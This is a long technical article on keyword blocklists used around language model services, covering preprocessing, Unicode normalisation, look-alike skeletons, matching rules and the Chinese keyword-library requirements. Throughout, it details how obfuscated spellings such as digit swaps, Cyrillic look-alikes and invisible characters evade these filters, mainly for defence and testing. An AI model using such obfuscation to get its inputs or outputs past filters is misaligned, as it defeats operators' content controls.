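# Character-level obfuscation and keyword-based content filters: what a blocklist matches, what it misses, and when that matters for a language model

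## What a keyword filter does in a language model service

A keyword filter is a program that searches a text for words and phrases on a list, called a blocklist, and takes some action, usually blocking the text, when it finds one. Each item on the list is an entry. Forums, chat rooms, e-mail providers and online games ran such filters long before chatbots existed. Companies that offer large language models, the systems that produce text in services such as ChatGPT, now run them too, on what users type and what the models write.

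A keyword filter compares characters and has no access to meaning. The same word can appear in different surface forms, such as "banana", "BANANAS" or "b4nana", so most filters modify the text before comparing it, for instance by converting it to lowercase. The ordered series of these steps is called the preprocessing pipeline. It affects which spellings a filter catches at least as much as the blocklist does, and someone who knows the steps can work out many of the results without running the filter.

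### The path of a message

A chatbot service can filter text at two points. An input filter checks the user's question before the model reads it. If the filter finds nothing, the model writes an answer, and an output filter checks that answer before the user sees it. Some services have only one of the two filters. Either filter can be a blocklist, a learned classifier (a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts into acceptable and unacceptable), or both in sequence.

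When a keyword filter finds a match, the service may refuse the request, mask the word, log the match or end the conversation. On Chinese chatbots, according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, a sensitive word in either the user's input or the model's output forces the user to restart the conversation. ChinaTalk describes this filter as an extra layer on top of the training that steers the model away from certain subjects. ChinaTalk is an outside commentator, and it hedges its description with "likely".

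Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still producing it. An output filter then has to check unfinished text, and may find a match only after the user has read half the reply. In a comment on Bit Wise's explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a reader described how DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, began to answer a sensitive question, then refused and deleted the whole answer. An output filter on a streamed answer would produce this sequence, but the anecdote doesn't show whether a keyword list or a classifier triggered the deletion.

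A blocklist can also check text that one model writes for another. Cosmos, a family of models that generate video, checks its text prompts with both a blocklist and a language-model-based filter called Aegis. NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail* reports that both also check "upsampled" prompts, which a language model has rewritten at greater length. The blocklist can't check the output, which is video, so a classifier sorts the frames into safe and unsafe and a separate module blurs faces.

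### Why operators keep a list

A classifier can detect the reference to a banana in "the curved yellow fruit in every lunchbox", even though the phrase contains neither the word "banana" nor a variant spelling of it. A list of words can't do that, but blocklists are still used.

Services use keyword filters partly because they require little computation. Searching a text for ten thousand entries can take barely longer than searching it for ten. The Aho–Corasick algorithm, a standard method since 1975, combines all the entries into one structure, then reads the text once, character by character. Once the structure is built, the search time depends on the length of the text and the number of matches, not on the number of entries. A classifier usually has to run a neural network on every message, which takes more computation.

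A list is also predictable, because the same text always gives the same result. When that result is wrong, the operator can find the entry responsible and delete it, whereas retraining a classifier to correct one mistake can shift its scores on other texts. Lists also work well for fixed names, such as a person's name or a product code, which have few ordinary spellings and often no labelled examples from which a classifier could learn. An operator can add such a name to a list and enforce it within hours. ChinaTalk's examples of what the Chinese filters respond to include the names of Communist Party leaders.

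### Legal duties to keep a keyword list

Some operators keep a list because a regulator expects one. China is the clear example, though the figure of 10,000 keywords in its rules is not a flat legal minimum.

The current text is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654—2025, in force since 1 November 2025. Under clause 6.5, providers "shall" check what users enter by "keywords, classification models, and other means". This does not clearly require keywords in particular, because the Chinese wording (关键词、分类模型等方式) can equally mean "means such as keywords or classification models", and the standard's own assessment guide cites the two as examples of a suitable measure. Clause 6.7 goes further for models that run on the user's own device. The provider must review generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries"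 and must regularly update those libraries whenever the device is online, a requirement that makes little sense without a library.

Under Appendix B, the keyword library should contain at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of eight risks under the heading of "socialist core values" (subversion, terrorism and pornography among them) and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These quotas add up to only 2,500, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The provider should also update the library at least once a week. However, Appendix B is for reference. The Chinese original, from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR, 2025), labels it 资料性 ("informative"), whereas the clauses of the main text are binding.

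The figure of 10,000 predates the standard and was already in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. The standard builds on that document, whose main text says the keyword library "shall be comprehensive" and its total size "should not be less than 10,000". Failing a "should" provision did not change the overall result of a provider's safety assessment, so 10,000 was not a pass mark in the earlier document, and it is not one in the standard either.

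The standard seems to be applied more strictly than its wording requires. Bit Wise described the May 2024 draft as a recommended standard without legal force that might become binding in effect, and listed a keyword blocking list among three documents that a developer submits with its licence application. A 2026 Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq, *当AI成为“陪伴者”* ("When AI becomes a companion"), includes GB/T 45654-2025 among the current compliance requirements for AI services. A company applying for a licence therefore has good reason to prepare a keyword library, with 10,000 entries as the obvious target.

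### The matched set

How much a list of any size covers depends on what each entry catches. Write f for the preprocessing pipeline, a function that takes a string and returns the reworked string. Let k be an entry and x a text. The filter also needs a matching rule, which fixes what counts as an occurrence. Then:

Entry k catches text x exactly when f(k) occurs in f(x) under the matching rule.

The matched set of k consists of all the surface forms s that k catches:

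M(k) = { s : f(k) occurs in f(s) under the matching rule }

A blocklist with the single entry "banana" and a whole-word rule matches x when some word in f(x) equals f(k), with spaces and punctuation as the boundaries between words. A filter that matches inside longer words would also catch "bananas". With no preprocessing, f returns every string unchanged, so M(banana) contains only "banana". The filter misses "Banana" at the start of a sentence because computers store "B" and "b" under different codes.

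Now let f be case folding, which replaces each capital letter with its lowercase form. Each of the six letters in "banana" can be uppercase or lowercase, so the filter now matches 2⁶ = 64 strings instead of one. It still doesn't match "bananas" or "b4nana", because case folding doesn't remove the added "s" or the digit.

| Text contains | No preprocessing | Case folding |
|---|---|---|
| banana | caught | caught |
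| Banana, BANANA, bAnAnA | missed | caught |
| bananas | missed | missed |
| b4nana | missed | missed |
| Banana Republic (the clothing chain) | passes, correctly | blocked, wrongly |

### False positives, misses and evasion

A filter can produce a false positive, by blocking an acceptable text, or a miss, by passing a text that contains the blocked word in some form. Suppose an operator blocks "banana" to keep the fruit out of conversation but considers a question about the clothing shop Banana Republic acceptable. Without preprocessing, the question passes only because its capital "B" doesn't match the lowercase entry. Case folding lets the filter catch the 63 other capitalizations of the word, but it also blocks the question about the shop.

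A false positive can do more than block one message. In 2024, TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending the service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard keeps the rule but lets the provider decide how many entries trigger it. If a provider's software counts every keyword match as such an entry, a customer could lose access after asking three questions about a shirt.

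The Chinese standard limits both kinds of error in the model's own refusals. Testers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and at most 5 per cent of the second, which allows 15 mistakes in a sample of 300. An operator could apply the same two limits to a keyword filter, and would need the limit on wrongful refusals because a filter that blocked every message would pass without it.

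A miss is an evasion only if the reader still recovers the blocked word. Most people read "b4nana" as "banana" at a glance, so it is an evasion when the filter passes it. A "b" followed by five number signs also passes, but it isn't an evasion unless the surrounding text reveals the word. An evasion doesn't have to be intentional. The plural "bananas" evades a whole-word filter for "banana", and so does an accidental misspelling.

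An input filter checks text that goes to the model, and an output filter checks text that goes to the user. The model receives character codes while the user sees shapes on a screen, so they may not recover the same words from an obfuscated string. A spelling that gets past both filters can therefore be an evasion at one and a harmless miss at the other, where the recipient can't recover the blocked term. A tester who only counts the strings that pass will overstate the damage, and also has to check whether the model or user could recover the blocked term.

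### When an added step removes forms

Adding a step to the pipeline usually widens the set of forms that match an entry. When single words are compared, a final step applied identically to entry and text can add matches but cannot remove any. If entry k matches form s because f(k) = f(s), then g(f(k)) = g(f(s)) for any further step g, so the two still match.

Real pipelines break these conditions fairly easily. For example, a developer may lowercase the text but not the blocklist. The entry "Banana" then matches nothing, even if the user typed "Banana" exactly, because the lowercased text contains no capital letters.

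The order of the steps in a filter's pipeline also matters. A pipeline that replaces "4" with "a" turns "b4nana" into "banana" and catches it. If an earlier step deletes all digits, the filter compares "bnana" with the blocklist instead and misses it.

The proof also assumes that the text still splits into the same words. If the filter treats a hyphen as a word boundary, it finds "banana" in "banana-flavoured" and catches it. If a new step deletes hyphens first, the text becomes "bananaflavoured", which doesn't match the entry "banana". The same step lets the filter catch "ba-nana", which it used to miss. A developer who added the step for "ba-nana" and tests only that spelling won't notice that the filter now misses "banana-flavoured".

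### Forum filters and spam

These problems are decades older than chatbots. Early word filters on internet forums searched each post for fixed strings and replaced them with asterisks or a milder word. Some forum software permanently changed the stored post, while other software masked the word only on display, so a user could sometimes uncover it by quoting the post.

Users who knew about the filter swapped a letter for a digit or an asterisk, put symbols between letters, or misspelled words. Administrators added the common substitutions to their lists, and some banned evasion in the forum's rules. Others had the filter ignore spaces and punctuation. This removes word boundaries, so the filter has to match anywhere in the string. It catches "b a n a n a" and "b.a.n.a.n.a", but it also blocks "urban analysis", which contains "banana" once the space is removed.

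The same exchange took place over e-mail spam in the 1990s and 2000s. Mail filters blocked messages that contained certain product names, and by the early 2000s senders selling those products routinely misspelled the names, broke them up with punctuation or replaced letters with digits. They had to keep the names legible, because a recipient who could not read a product's name would not buy it. Disguising a word from a program while keeping it legible to a person is evasion in the strict sense.

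Mail providers came to rely more on statistical filters, which estimate from past mail how strongly each word indicates spam. Such a filter can use an odd spelling as evidence if, for example, only spammers write a word with a digit in the middle. A plain blocklist cannot use the spelling this way, so it catches "b4nana" only if its pipeline first converts the word to "banana" or somebody adds "b4nana" to the list by hand.

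## Normalising characters before matching

Microsoft runs a public server for Copilot, its AI assistant, on the chat platform Discord. In March 2026, the news site Windows Latest found that the server blocked every message containing "Microslop", a mocking nickname for the company. The sender saw a notice about an inappropriate phrase, and nobody else saw the message. Windows Latest posted about the block on X, and users of the server soon found that "Microsl0p", with a zero for the second "o", went through.

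Microsoft then stopped accounts that had posted "Microslop" from sending messages, hid the message history in parts of the server and disabled posting for many users. A spokesperson told Windows Latest that spammers had flooded the channel and that the company had added "temporary filters for select terms" to slow them. The server accepted the word again by the time Windows Central published *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt by banning the word “Microslop”*. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server* quotes messages including "I'm just here to say Microslop."

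No reporter described how the filter compared text, but "Microsl0p" got through, so nothing in the filter turned the zero into an "o". Character normalisation, which replaces different encodings or look-alikes of a character with one standard character, could have made that change. It could not have caught "Sloppysoft", which a user proposed in the conversation PC Gamer recorded, because that is a new word rather than a new spelling of "Microslop".

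### Listing variants or normalising the text

The obvious repair is to add "Microsl0p" to the blocklist. This works for one variant, but the number of variants grows by multiplication. If a writer can produce the letter at position i in v_i ways, the whole word has

v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

forms. Suppose "a" may appear as "a", "4", "@" or the Cyrillic letter "а", and "b" and "n" have one form each. Then "banana" has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 forms. A fifth way of writing "a", such as the Greek alpha, raises the total to 125, so the operator has to add 61 entries because of one character.

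Including capitals raises the number of variants to 6³ × 2³ = 1,728, because "a" now has six forms (the original four plus "A" and the Cyrillic capital "А"), and "b" and "n" have two each. A list of 10,000 similar words would need more than 17 million entries. The Aho–Corasick algorithm could still search a text for all of them in one pass, but the program would first have to build and store a structure containing every entry, and rebuild it whenever someone noticed another look-alike.

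Four rules normalise the same 1,728 forms. One folds capitals to lowercase, and the other three replace "4", "@" and Cyrillic "а" with "a". The filter looks up each character of the message once in a table of these rules and compares the result with one entry. Handling a new look-alike takes one more line in the table, which works for every entry on the list.

A regular expression can allow several characters at one position, so the single pattern `b[a4@]n[a4@]n[a4@]` covers 27 forms. The operator can choose which substitutions to allow for each entry, which helps when a substitution is safe in a long word and harmful in a short one. However, somebody has to write or generate a pattern for every entry.

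A blocklist can't include every variant of a word, because a writer can repeat a letter any number of times or put any number of invisible characters between two letters. Even allowing at most one invisible character in each of the five gaps in "banana" multiplies the number of variants by 2⁵ = 32. A rule that deletes invisible characters works however many the writer inserts.

In each step below, the filter should normalise a copy of the message and compare it with blocklist entries normalised the same way. The model or the user still receives the original, so damage to the copy matters only if it causes a wrong match.

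### Case folding

Case folding lets a filter match the capitalised forms of a word, but it doesn't change digits, accents or look-alike letters from other scripts. It differs slightly from the lowercase function in a programming language.

In Turkish, the lowercase of "I" is a dotless "ı", so a program that follows Turkish rules can turn "MICROSLOP" into "mıcroslop" and fail to match it to "microslop" on a blocklist. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, defines a default case folding that doesn't depend on the computer's language setting. Full case folding also replaces the German "ß" with "ss", so "straße" matches "STRASSE".

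Case folding removes every distinction that depends on capitals. This affects abbreviations more than names such as Banana Republic, because an entry for "IT" will match the pronoun "it" in almost every message.

### Compatibility normalisation

Unicode contains many styled or spaced versions of ordinary letters and digits, which the normalisation form NFKC replaces with the ordinary characters. The developer paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* lists examples such as full-width letters (each as wide as a Chinese or Japanese character), superscript digits, joined letters such as "ﬁ" and mathematical bold letters. A filter that applies NFKC therefore catches "ｂａｎａｎａ" with the entry "banana".

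NFKC normalisation doesn't change the Cyrillic "а" in "bаnana", so a filter that blocks "banana" still misses it. NFKC converts the full-width "ａ" to a Latin "a" because Unicode classes it as a variant of that letter, but the Cyrillic "а" is a letter of another alphabet that happens to have the same shape. Greek omicron stays unchanged for the same reason.

The filter should apply NFKC before case folding, or fold case again afterwards. The mathematical bold capital "𝐁" has no lowercase mapping in Unicode, so case folding leaves it unchanged. If NFKC runs after that, it turns "𝐁anana" into "Banana", which doesn't match the folded blocklist entry "banana".

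This normalisation loses little in ordinary prose, though it turns "x²" into "x2" and merges some symbols that specialists keep apart. In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo cites the designers of the Rust programming language, who chose a milder normalisation because mathematicians want to use two forms of the Greek letter pi side by side. A content filter rarely needs to distinguish the two forms.

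### Invisible characters

A zero-width space or a soft hyphen between the letters of "banana" leaves the word looking normal on most screens, but the extra character makes the match fail. NFKC keeps these characters. They have the Unicode property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, so the filter can delete every character with that property. Unicode also defines NFKC_Casefold, a single operation that folds case, applies the compatibility replacements and deletes the ignorable characters.

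The filter has to delete the character rather than replace it with a space, because a space would split "banana" in two. Spaces and punctuation marks that people type inside a word are a different problem because they also separate real words. The next section covers them.

Some languages need invisible characters. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026), the current version of Unicode Technical Standard 39, gives a Persian example. One string of six letters means "names of". With a zero-width non-joiner (a character that stops two letters from connecting) before the fifth letter, it means "a letter". A filter that deletes this character makes the two expressions identical, so a blocklist entry for one also blocks the other. In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner to display correctly. Deleting the joiner from a copy used only for matching does no harm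 to the name, but deleting it from the original message would misspell it.

### Accents

Neither case folding nor NFKC removes the accents from "bánàna". Unicode can represent "á" as one character or as an "a" followed by a combining accent. The normalisation form NFD splits the single character into the pair, and the filter can then delete the combining marks, leaving "banana".

This catches any accent that Unicode can separate from its letter. Unicode can't separate the stroke from the Danish and Norwegian "ø" or the Polish "ł", so "Microsløp" comes out unchanged. A filter needs an entry in its substitution table for each of these letters.

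Removing accents can make different words identical. In French, "pêche" (peach) and "péché" (sin) both become "peche", so a filter that blocks the first will also block the second. Removing combining marks does more damage outside the Latin alphabet, where a mark can be part of the letter's identity. For example, the Japanese character が (ga) becomes か (ka). An operator can avoid this by removing marks only from Latin letters.

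A filter can also look for marks that have no plausible use. The optional checks that Hadley and Pournader suggest include tests for the same mark twice in a row, more than four marks in a row, and a mark that blends into its letter, such as an extra dot above an "i". They propose these checks for identifiers, meaning usernames, domain names and other strings that point to one particular thing. In a chat message, several marks on one letter are sometimes decoration, so it may be better to log them than to block them.

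### The look-alike skeleton

For the Cyrillic "а", the filter needs a table that maps characters by shape. Unicode publishes one in confusables.txt, and paultendo counts about 6,565 characters in it. In a later post, *Who does confusable detection actually protect?*, paultendo gives 6,247 and adds that virtually every mapping leads to a Latin letter.

Technical Standard 39 uses the file to compute what it calls a skeleton. For text that runs from left to right, Hadley and Pournader define four steps:

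1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete the characters with the default-ignorable property.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, the character or characters that the file assigns to its shape.
4. Apply NFD again.

A character with no line in the file is its own prototype. Two strings are confusable when their skeletons are equal. For example, "bаnana" with a Cyrillic "а" and the all-Latin "banana" both have the skeleton "banana". A prototype can have more than one character, as when the joined letter "œ" becomes "oe". Hebrew and Arabic text needs extra steps before these four, because a computer can store its characters in a different order from the one shown on screen.

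None of the four steps folds case or removes accents, so the skeleton doesn't replace the earlier parts of the pipeline. It doesn't replace NFKC either, because paultendo found 31 characters that the two map differently. One is the long "ſ" of old printed books. The file maps it to "f", which it resembles, whereas NFKC maps it to "s". A filter that uses only the skeleton therefore turns "Microſlop" into "Microflop" and misses it, but applying NFKC first lets the filter catch the word. The other 30 characters are styled versions of capital "I", zero and one.

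A blocklist is meant to recover the word and not just its outline, so it should apply NFKC first. In paultendo's count, the Unicode 16.0 file maps about 1,400 single characters to a Latin letter or digit, and NFKC alone converts 797 of them to ordinary characters. In the earlier post, paultendo treats the 31 conflicts as wrong entries in the file, but the later post withdraws that judgement and calls them correct descriptions of shape. NFKC should still come first for a blocklist, since "Microflop" is the wrong answer either way.

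Hadley and Pournader warn that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". They intend a program to compute two skeletons, compare them and discard them. A filter that follows this advice converts both the message and every blocklist entry to skeletons. This matters even for plain English, because the file maps "m" to "rn", which looks like it in many fonts. A filter that converted only the message would turn "microslop" into "rnicroslop" and miss the blocklist entry "microslop", even though the user had typed the word exactly.

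When the filter converts both sides, the same mapping lets it catch "rnicroslop". The mapping also gives "modem" and "modern" the same skeleton, "rnodern". Ergo, a chat server, uses skeletons to stop people from imitating one another's nicknames, and paultendo reports that its developers removed the mapping to avoid such false positives. Hadley and Pournader allow such changes as long as the developer publishes a precise list of them.

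A new Unicode version can change a character's prototype, so an operator who stores the skeletons of the blocklist entries has to recompute them after every update. If the filter converts messages with one version and entries with another, it can miss a word it used to match, even though nobody has edited the list.

### Digits and symbols used as letters

People read "b4nana" as "banana" because they know the convention of writing 4 for "a", not because they mistake one character for the other. The filter therefore needs a second table, separate from its table of visual look-alikes, that maps 4 and @ to "a", 3 to "e", 0 to "o", and 5 and $ to "s".

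The digit 1 is harder, since writers use it for both "i" and "l". With the rule 1 → l, the filter catches "Micros1op" but misses "M1croslop", which becomes "mlcroslop". The rule 1 → i reverses the two results. An operator can try both readings, which doubles the number of candidates for every 1 in the word. Or the operator can replace "i", "l" and "1" with the same letter in both the message and the blocklist entries. This catches both spellings with one comparison, but it also makes "fail" match "fall".

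The main drawback of normalising is that it can turn digits meant as digits into letters. paultendo gives the example of "account10", written with a styled 1, which a look-alike table turns into "accountlo". A filter that matches inside words would then block it if the blocklist had a short entry such as "lo". Long entries are much safer. Hardly any number or product code will turn into "banana", partly because "n" has no common digit form.

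The filter can avoid many of the errors by applying the table only to words that contain at least one letter, so that "2026" and "10" stay numbers while "b4nana" becomes "banana". It will still change codes such as "A4" or "MP3", and it will miss words written only in digits and symbols. For short entries, the operator may prefer to leave the table out and list the two or three spellings that people use.

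### Repeated letters

"Baaanana" is as easy to read as "banana", and a filter can catch it by reducing every run of the same letter to one. The blocklist entries must be reduced the same way, because otherwise "apple" on the list would not match an "apple" in a message, which the filter has changed to "aple".

Reducing every run of a repeated letter to a single letter makes "coop" equal to "cop" and "too" equal to "to". English words almost never contain the same letter three times in a row, so a more careful filter changes only runs of three or more. It compares the message with the blocklist twice, once with each of those runs reduced to two letters and once with each reduced to one. This leaves "coop" alone and catches "baaanana" as "banana", but misses "baanana".

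A filter should collapse repeated letters near the end of normalisation, after substituting characters and folding case. In "ba4nana", no letter repeats until the substitution table turns the 4 into an "a", so a filter that collapses repeats before then is left with "baanana". The same happens with "bAanana" if case folding comes later, because "A" and "a" have different codes. Repeated digits should stay as they are, or 2000 becomes 20.

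### Case folding first or skeleton first

Some lowercase letters look like capitals from another script. ICANN (2021), the body that coordinates internet domain names, lists small Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin capitals, including "м" and "т", and notes that a reader would take the Cyrillic ".сом" for ".COM". A zero also looks more like a capital "O" than a lowercase one. The order of case folding and skeleton conversion therefore matters, and "Microslop" contains several of the letters affected.

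The result depends on four mappings. According to paultendo, the file maps the digit 0 to a capital "O", "m" to "rn", and a capital "I" to a small "l". Hadley and Pournader's worked example turns the Greek capital alpha into a Latin "A", and the comparison below assumes that the Greek capital mu, "Μ", becomes a Latin "M" in the same way. Unicode data change between versions, and the final files for the current version, 18.0.0, are in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026). An operator should check these four mappings there before relying on them.

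The main failure described next would disappear if the target for plain zero were a small "o" rather than a capital. The table of styled zeros in paultendo's post on the 31 conflicts does show a small "o", perhaps because paultendo lowercased the targets.

If a filter folds case before computing skeletons, the entry "Microslop" becomes "microslop" and then "rnicroslop". "MICROSLOP" produces the same skeleton, so the filter catches it. It misses "Microsl0p", which becomes "microsl0p" and then "rnicroslOp", because the zero becomes a capital "O" only after case folding has finished. It also misses the word spelled with an initial Greek "Μ", because folding turns that letter into "μ", which no longer looks like a Latin "m".

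If the filter takes the skeleton before folding case, the entry keeps its capital "M" and becomes "microslop" after folding. "Microsl0p" becomes "MicroslOp" and then "microslop", so it matches, as does the Greek form. But the filter misses the blocked word in plain Latin capitals. The skeleton turns "MICROSLOP" into "MlCROSLOP", because a capital "I" looks like a small "l", and folding leaves "mlcroslop". The filter also misses "microslop" in plain lowercase, because the skeleton changes the "m" to "rn".

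| Form in the message | Fold, then skeleton | Skeleton, then fold | Either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microslop | caught | caught | caught |
| microslop | caught | missed | caught |
| MICROSLOP | caught | missed | caught |
| Microsl0p | missed | caught | caught |
| Μicroslop (Greek capital mu) | missed | caught | caught |
| MicrosIop (capital I for l) | missed | caught | caught |
| MICROSL0P | missed | missed | missed |

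A filter that compares text under both orders and blocks it when either produces a match catches six of the seven forms, while the single orders catch three and four. It does about twice the work and produces the false positives of both. It still misses "MICROSL0P", because the zero prevents a match under one order and the capital "I" prevents a match under the other.

A second case folding at the end of the fold-first order fixes this. "MICROSL0P" becomes "microsl0p", then "rnicroslOp", then "rnicroslop", and matches. Because the second folding comes last and applies to both the text and the blocklist, it can't undo a match between single words, so the filter still catches the other forms. The two orders together then catch all seven. They still miss the nickname in all capitals with a Greek "Μ", which again combines a weakness of each order.

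Ergo takes the skeleton before casefolding. paultendo quotes its developers' reason, that "casefolding first would lose some information about visual confusability". For example, the capital Greek nu, "Ν", is indistinguishable from a Latin "N", so "BAΝANA" with a Greek nu reads as "BANANA". The lowercase nu is "ν", which paultendo's font comparisons pair with the Latin "v". After folding, the best that a look-alike table can produce is "bavana".

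For a blocklist, editing the mapping table is probably simpler than running the steps in two orders. If the operator deletes the mappings for "m" and capital "I", then takes the skeleton before folding case, one comparison catches every form in the table except "MicrosIop". It also no longer catches "rnicroslop", but both spellings are rarer in ordinary messages than a word typed in capitals.

The comparison also limits what we can infer from the Discord case. A filter that used the full Unicode look-alike file would still have let "Microsl0p" through if it folded case only before applying the file's substitutions. Discord's filter more likely had no look-alike table, but letting "Microsl0p" through doesn't prove that.

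### Ordinary text in Cyrillic and Greek

Converting text to skeletons replaces every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a", even in ordinary Russian sentences. The Russian word "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" because all three of its letters have Latin lookalikes. A filter with the entry "cop" would therefore block a Russian complaint about litter in the street. Greek has similar cases in capitals, such as "ΜΟΝΟ" ("only"), which looks exactly like the Latin "MONO".

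Hadley and Pournader expect this, noting that a test for look-alikes across alphabets is likely to flag many legitimate strings in Latin and Cyrillic. Flagging a username does only modest harm because the person can choose another one, but a Russian speaker who runs into an English blocklist can't choose another word for litter each time.

A check for mixed alphabets avoids most of the harm. Unicode assigns each character to one or more scripts, such as Latin or Cyrillic, and a word mixes scripts if its characters have no script in common. A filter that takes skeletons only of mixed-script words catches "Bаnana" with one Cyrillic "а" but leaves the all-Cyrillic "сор" alone.

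Unicode classes digits, most symbols and mathematical bold letters as common to all scripts, so the mixed-script check doesn't flag "b4nana" or a word containing mathematical bold letters. NFKC and the substitution table have to convert those characters before the check runs. The check also misses words written wholly in look-alikes from one alphabet. Hadley and Pournader give the example of "ѕсоре", five Cyrillic letters that look like the English "scope".

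A Cyrillic word that looks like a Latin one is suspicious in an English message but may be innocent in a Russian one. The standard gives a similar example for domain names, where a Cyrillic imitation of "circle" is reasonable under the Cyrillic ending ".рф" but suspect under ".com". A filter can likewise take the skeleton of a Cyrillic word only if the surrounding words are in Latin script, but it will then mishandle Russian words quoted in English text. Some English names also mix scripts on purpose, such as the standard's example "Toys-Я-Us", although a mixed word causes a false positive only if its skeleton matches a blocklist entry.

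How often these errors occur depends on who uses the service. An English-only support chat may never apply the skeleton to a Russian sentence, while a general chatbot will apply it to thousands. An operator can only find the error rate by measuring false positives on realistic text.

### Software that generates disguised words

Listing variants is a poor way to block them, but it is useful for testing a filter. Companies find phishing sites with dnstwist, a program that, as paultendo describes, substitutes look-alike characters from a curated set into a domain name to generate names an impostor might register. A tester can likewise expand the blocklist entry "banana" into its 64 forms, or 1,728 with capitals, and run each through the filter.

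The generator shouldn't share its table with the filter. If both map "4" to "a" and neither contains Greek alpha, the filter will get a perfect score on the test but miss every alpha in real use. A test with the shared table still has some value because it exposes mistakes in the order of the steps. For instance, it would have shown that the filter misses "MICROSL0P" in either order, even though the table contains every substitution in the word.

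Unicode's confusables.txt is incomplete. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared images of characters and found 793 candidate lookalikes missing from the file. The closest pair, a letter from ancient inscriptions and a small "l", had a similarity score of 0.998, where 1 means identical images. Of the 793 candidates, 377 resemble "l", "i" or "j", which are little more than vertical strokes.

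The score measures how similar two characters look, not whether readers confuse them. Several of the highest-ranked pairs also compare a character in one font with a Latin letter in another, and a user's screen may show neither font. So probably far fewer than 793 of the missing characters would pass for a Latin letter in a chat window. A tester can still use the list to build a table that the filter's developer didn't write.

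## Splitting text into words and choosing a matching rule

After normalising a message's characters, a filter still needs a rule for where a blocklist entry may match. For example, if "banana" is blocked, the rule determines whether the filter also matches the first six letters of "bananaquit", the name of a songbird.

### Substring, whole-word and phrase matching

Under substring matching, an entry matches wherever its characters appear in sequence, even inside a longer word. Under whole-word matching, the filter splits the text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation, and an entry matches only a complete word. An entry can also be a phrase, such as "banana bread", which matches when its words follow one another.

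| Text | Substring "banana" | Whole word "banana" | Phrase "banana bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a banana | caught | caught | passes |
| banana bread | caught | caught | caught |
| bananas | caught | missed | passes |
| a bananaquit | blocked, wrongly | passes, correctly | passes, correctly |
| b.a.n.a.n.a | missed | missed | passes |

Neither substring matching nor whole-word matching catches "b.a.n.a.n.a". The full stops interrupt the sequence of letters that substring matching looks for. A whole-word filter splits the text into six one-letter tokens or, if it splits only at spaces, keeps it as one token that includes the full stops. None of these tokens equals "banana".

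Products differ in whether a blocklist entry matches inside longer words by default. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist* describes a gateway (a program that checks requests on their way to a language model) in which the entry "foo" matches "foobar". TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* describes a similar gateway that matches only whole words unless the operator changes the setting. Stream, which sells moderation software, also leaves substring matching off by default. If an operator moves an unchanged blocklist containing "banana" from one product to another, the filter may therefore start blocking "bananaquit" or stop blocking "bananas".

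Some software lets the operator choose a matching rule for each entry. Discord's *Auto Moderation* lists four rules. The entry `banana` matches only the whole word, `banana*` matches words that begin with "banana", `*banana` matches words that end with it, and `*banana*` matches it anywhere. The entry `banana*` catches "bananas", but it also blocks "bananaquit", the name of a bird.

A phrase is useful when a single word would match too much. In Discord's example, the entry "this is bananas" blocks only messages that contain the whole expression, so a message with just "is bananas" passes. The filter should compare sequences of word tokens rather than raw strings. With raw strings, the entry "banana bread" fails to match when two spaces or a line break separate the words, and it wrongly matches "banana breadfruit".

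### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996, the profanity filter at the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the second to fifth letters of its name spell an obscene word. Programmers have called this kind of false positive the Scunthorpe problem ever since. Residents of Penistone and Clitheroe have had the same trouble.

Substring matching produces these errors because it ignores the letters on either side of a match, and short strings are likely to appear inside unrelated words. In 2004, Craig Cockburn couldn't use his surname on Hotmail, and a filter at his workplace flagged his job title because "specialist" contains the name of the drug Cialis. Hotmail first told him to replace the "o" in his surname with a zero, a substitution that evades the filter.

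The damage is more visible when a filter replaces the match instead of blocking the message. Filters that changed "ass" to "butt" wherever it appeared turned "classic" into "clbuttic".

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. Protect AI's *Ban Substrings Scanner* documents a prompt filter, with sample code that bans the names of a financial company's competitors. One of the names is "Citi", and the code uses case-insensitive substring matching, so anyone who copies it will block prompts containing "cities", "citizens" or "capacities". The explanation below the code describes whole-word matching, so readers who rely on it won't expect this.

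The same sample lacks a comma between "Chase" and "M1 Finance". Python joins adjacent strings, so the filter looks for "ChaseM1 Finance" and misses either name on its own. Adding the comma would fix that but create a worse problem, because the filter would then match "purchase", which contains "chase".

A common fix is a list of exempt words, such as "bananaquit". The filter should exempt only the matching stretch of text, not the whole message, or anyone could get "banana" through by also writing "bananaquit". The exemption list also has to grow with the blocklist. Discord allows at most 100 exemptions in a custom keyword rule, which can hold 1,000 blocked terms according to Discord's help page.

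Whole-word matching prevents embedded matches, but it also misses listed words inside compounds that are written as one word, as in German. With the entry "Banane", it misses "Bananenschale" (banana skin). Substring matching catches that compound, but with the entry "sex" it also blocks "Staatsexamen" (state examination). Neither rule helps when the whole word is on the list but harmless in context. In 2004, for example, school computers in Britain blocked e-mails about the pantomime *Dick Whittington*.

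### Punctuation, apostrophes, underscores and hyphens

Whole-word filters differ in how they define where a word ends. Discord says a whole word "must be surrounded by whitespace". Taken literally, this rule misses "banana!". ByteChef, a tool for automating tasks, instead requires that no letter, digit or underscore be next to the keyword, so "cat" matches "cat!" but not "cats". The regular-expression marker `\b`, which Stream recommends for whole words, usually works the same way.

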